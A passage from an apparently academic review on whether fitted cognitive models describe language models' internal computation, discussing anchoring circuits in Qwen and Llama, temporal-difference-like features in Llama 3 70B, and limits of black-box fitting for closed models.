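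*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but that different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. The second claim holds only if "mechanism" covers everything from the prompt to the sampler. The same network gives different answers at temperatures of 0 and 2, although its internal computation for a given prompt is the same.

### Evidence for the steps

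To support a claim about the steps of a network's internal computation, researchers need to find a variable from the fitted model inside the network, show that it varies as the fitted model predicts, and show that altering it changes behaviour as predicted. Finding information about the variable with a probe meets only part of this requirement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information.

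If a language model estimates like a static Bayesian observer with a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior weight of 0.3, its internal representation of the prior mean should shift when the range of stimuli shifts and stay the same when only the current marker changes. If a researcher changes the represented mean from 0.5 to 0.3, every answer should fall by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

A network that only adds an offset to each reading could also pass this test, so the researcher should repeat it with blurred images. If blur raises the prior weight to 0.63, the same internal change should lower the answers by 0.13, whereas changing an offset would still lower them by 0.06. Another test would keep the image sharp and change only the network's internal signal of how reliable the image is. Setting this signal to its value for a blurred image should reduce the slope of the answers from 0.7 to 0.37.

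Ma and colleagues leave the study of internal representations to future work. Other studies provide some evidence about internal computation in the models they tested. In Cacioli's work on Weber's law, shifting the magnitude direction had little effect in the layers with the clearest logarithmic spacing. Dong and colleagues moved a fitted criterion by changing internal states, but did not show that the network compares evidence with a stored threshold.

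### Anchoring pathways in Qwen and Llama

Anchoring pulls an estimate toward an irrelevant number, much as a prior pulls it toward the middle of a range. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced this effect through Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. They gave the models 100 estimation questions with nine numbers as possible answers. An irrelevant sentence about a slot machine preceded each question and contained either a low or a high number from the answer options. In the control prompts, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced that number.

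Across all the questions, the high anchor raised Qwen2.5-7B's average answer by 13% of the range between the anchors, and the low anchor reduced it by 11%. In one question, where the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49, a 13% shift would be about 4.6 days. The shifts in Llama-3.1-8B were only about 4% in each direction.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number for each prompt. They chose the difference between two token scores:

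m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

In Qwen2.5-7B, the high anchor lowered m by 2.29 on average, which multiplies the odds of the anchor option against the correct one by about ten. But the change in m measured anchoring imperfectly. Its correlation with the shift in the average answer ranged from 0.75 for the high anchor in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.18 for the same anchor in the instruction-tuned version of that model.

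They then treated each network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The edges are the connections between them. The researchers estimated how much each edge contributed to the change in m and kept the highest-ranked ones as a circuit. To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with its values from the anchored run:

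recovery = (m with the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m in the control run − m with everything replaced)

If m is 3 in the control run, 1 with everything replaced, and 2.8 with only the circuit kept, the recovery is 0.9. The table shows the recovery for low anchors when the circuit contains 5% of the edges. Random circuits of this size recovered almost nothing.

| Language model | Its own low-anchor circuit | Its own high-anchor circuit | Low-anchor circuit of the other version |
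|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The anchor's influence on m is clearly uneven across the network. But the study's summary scores of 0.92 to 0.97 make the circuits look more precise than they are. Those scores average the recovery over all circuit sizes, with values above 1 cut to 1, so the sparsest 5% of the scale hardly affects them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 0.92 even though its 5% circuit recovers only 41% of the effect. The values of 1.74 and 1.86 mean the circuit overshot, presumably because it left out connections that work in the opposite direction.

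More than one circuit can explain the same effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for low and high anchors share 68% of their edges, and the high-anchor circuit explains the effect of low anchors at least as well as the low-anchor circuit does. But shared edges do not guarantee that a circuit will transfer well. The circuits of the untuned and tuned models overlap almost as much, yet they sometimes transfer badly.

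The experiment locates the anchor's influence but doesn't identify the calculation behind it. The network might average the anchor with its own estimate, recall facts that fit the anchor, or raise the score of any number that appears in the prompt. Any of these would affect m. Fitting an observer model could help distinguish them. If the network averages, both the shift and the signal along the circuit should grow in proportion to the distance between the anchor and the unanchored estimate.

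The two model families also differ in where the effect arises. The strongest edges begin in the middle and later layers of Qwen but in earlier layers of Llama. An observer model with one parameter for the anchor's influence could fit both families without showing this difference.

### Learning signals in Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, began with a fitted model and searched for its variables inside the network. The model was Q-learning, which learns the value Q of each action from rewards that may arrive later. After every action it calculates a temporal-difference error δ and uses it to update Q:

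δ = r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q

new Q = Q + α δ

Here r is the immediate reward, γ sets the importance of later rewards, and α is the learning rate.

Llama 3 70B played a game with two choices per round. The first choice, left or right, led to a state called Apple or Orange. Only the second choice, also left or right, gave rewards. Suppose all values start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. If the second choice earns 1 point, its prediction error is 1 and its value rises to 0.5. The next time the player enters the same state, the error for the first choice is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of that choice rises to 0.225. A myopic learner, with γ = 0, cannot learn which first choice is better because the values of both stay at 0.

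Llama completed 100 runs of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729, compared with 2,864 for the myopic learner (lower is better). This gap of 135 strongly favours Q-learning. A rule that repeats frequent choices did worse than chance. But if the fits cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the chosen action a typical probability of only about 55%, against 54% for the myopic learner and 50% for a coin toss.

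The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal state, here 8,192 numbers, as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted model's temporal-difference error, so it accounts for about a third of the error's variation. Choosing the best match from so many candidates tends to inflate a correlation, but the feature also jumped when the rewards or the effects of the choices changed unexpectedly partway through a game, as the error should.

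Setting this feature to zero reduced Llama's performance and made its choices less like a Q-learner's. Removing the feature in the same layer that was most weakly correlated with the error did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. That control may be too easy to pass, because a feature unrelated to the error may also be rarely active. A stricter control would be to remove an unrelated feature that is as active as the original.

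Demircan and colleagues found similar effects when Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a 25-square grid. Setting four error-like features to zero made the predictions clearly worse, while removing control features barely affected them.

In a third task, which involved no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 nodes in three groups and predicted the next node. Temporal-difference learning can also track which nodes are likely to come up later, and the error signal from this version correlated with Llama's features at up to 0.60. A measure of surprise reached only 0.18. Without this comparison, a feature that tracks surprise could be mistaken for one that tracks learning error, because an unexpected event raises both signals.

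In this task, removing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among 15 nodes would give 6.7%, so Llama kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing. Signals resembling the error also returned soon after the layer where the researchers removed the feature. Llama probably has several ways to compute or carry this information, and the feature is at most one of them.

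The study comes closer than the anchoring work to supporting a description of the network's steps, because it takes a variable from a fitted model, finds a counterpart in the network and alters it. But its interventions mainly test whether performance gets worse, which removing any useful feature could cause. A more specific test would halve the error signal after a reward and check whether the later change in preference is half as large.

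The study also does not show that the error updates a stored value, the algorithm's central step. Llama might instead recalculate the values before each choice from the earlier rounds in its context, and produce a signal resembling the error along the way. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain in detail how the signals arise and that the match with Q-learning is imperfect. Their conclusion that language models implement temporal-difference learning is therefore too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that one model, Llama 3 70B, uses signals resembling temporal-difference errors in three tasks.

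The features also depend partly on the method used to find them. Barez and colleagues list several problems with sparse autoencoders, including that they can learn different features when trained with different random seeds. Researchers could repeat the training with other seeds and check whether a similar feature appears and has the same effect.

### Models with closed weights

These internal tests are impossible when a company provides a model only through an API. Ku and colleagues note that outsiders can learn about many leading systems only from their behaviour. Black-box fitting is reasonable in such cases, and many practical questions can be answered without knowing the steps of the computation. A fitted model can predict how far estimates will lean toward the middle of a new range, or help detect whether an update has made a system rely more on blurred images. Researchers can check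 its predictions on new trials whether or not the network contains a prior.

To support a claim about internal computation, a fitted model must also reproduce behaviour outside the data used to select it. Sohail and colleagues found that some of their winning models failed to do this in simulations of whole games. Researchers should also report the prompt, sampling settings and language model version with each fitted parameter, because the parameter describes that combination.

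Indirect tasks can reveal behaviour that a direct question misses. Ku and colleagues describe a word-association test, adapted from psychology, in which GPT-4 often paired "Julia" with words such as "home" and "wedding", and "Ben" with "office" and "management". When asked directly whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotypes. One kind of answer therefore does not predict the other. This matters to anyone who uses the model, but it does not show how the network stores the associations.

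Black-box fits can also exclude strategies. If a closed model's answers follow the latest stimulus but the weight on the prior stays the same under heavy blur, the researcher can reject an observer that weights the stimulus by its reliability. This requires a separate test showing that the blur made the readings less precise. A prior weight that rises with blur is less informative, since simpler rules that respond to blur could also produce it.

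Researchers could strengthen inferences from agreement by fitting the same observer to several open-weight models and testing whether a certain pattern of answers reliably accompanies a certain internal variable. If it does, the same pattern in a closed model would be some evidence for that variable. One open model would not be enough, because Owusu and colleagues found that circuits can fail to transfer even between two versions of the same model.
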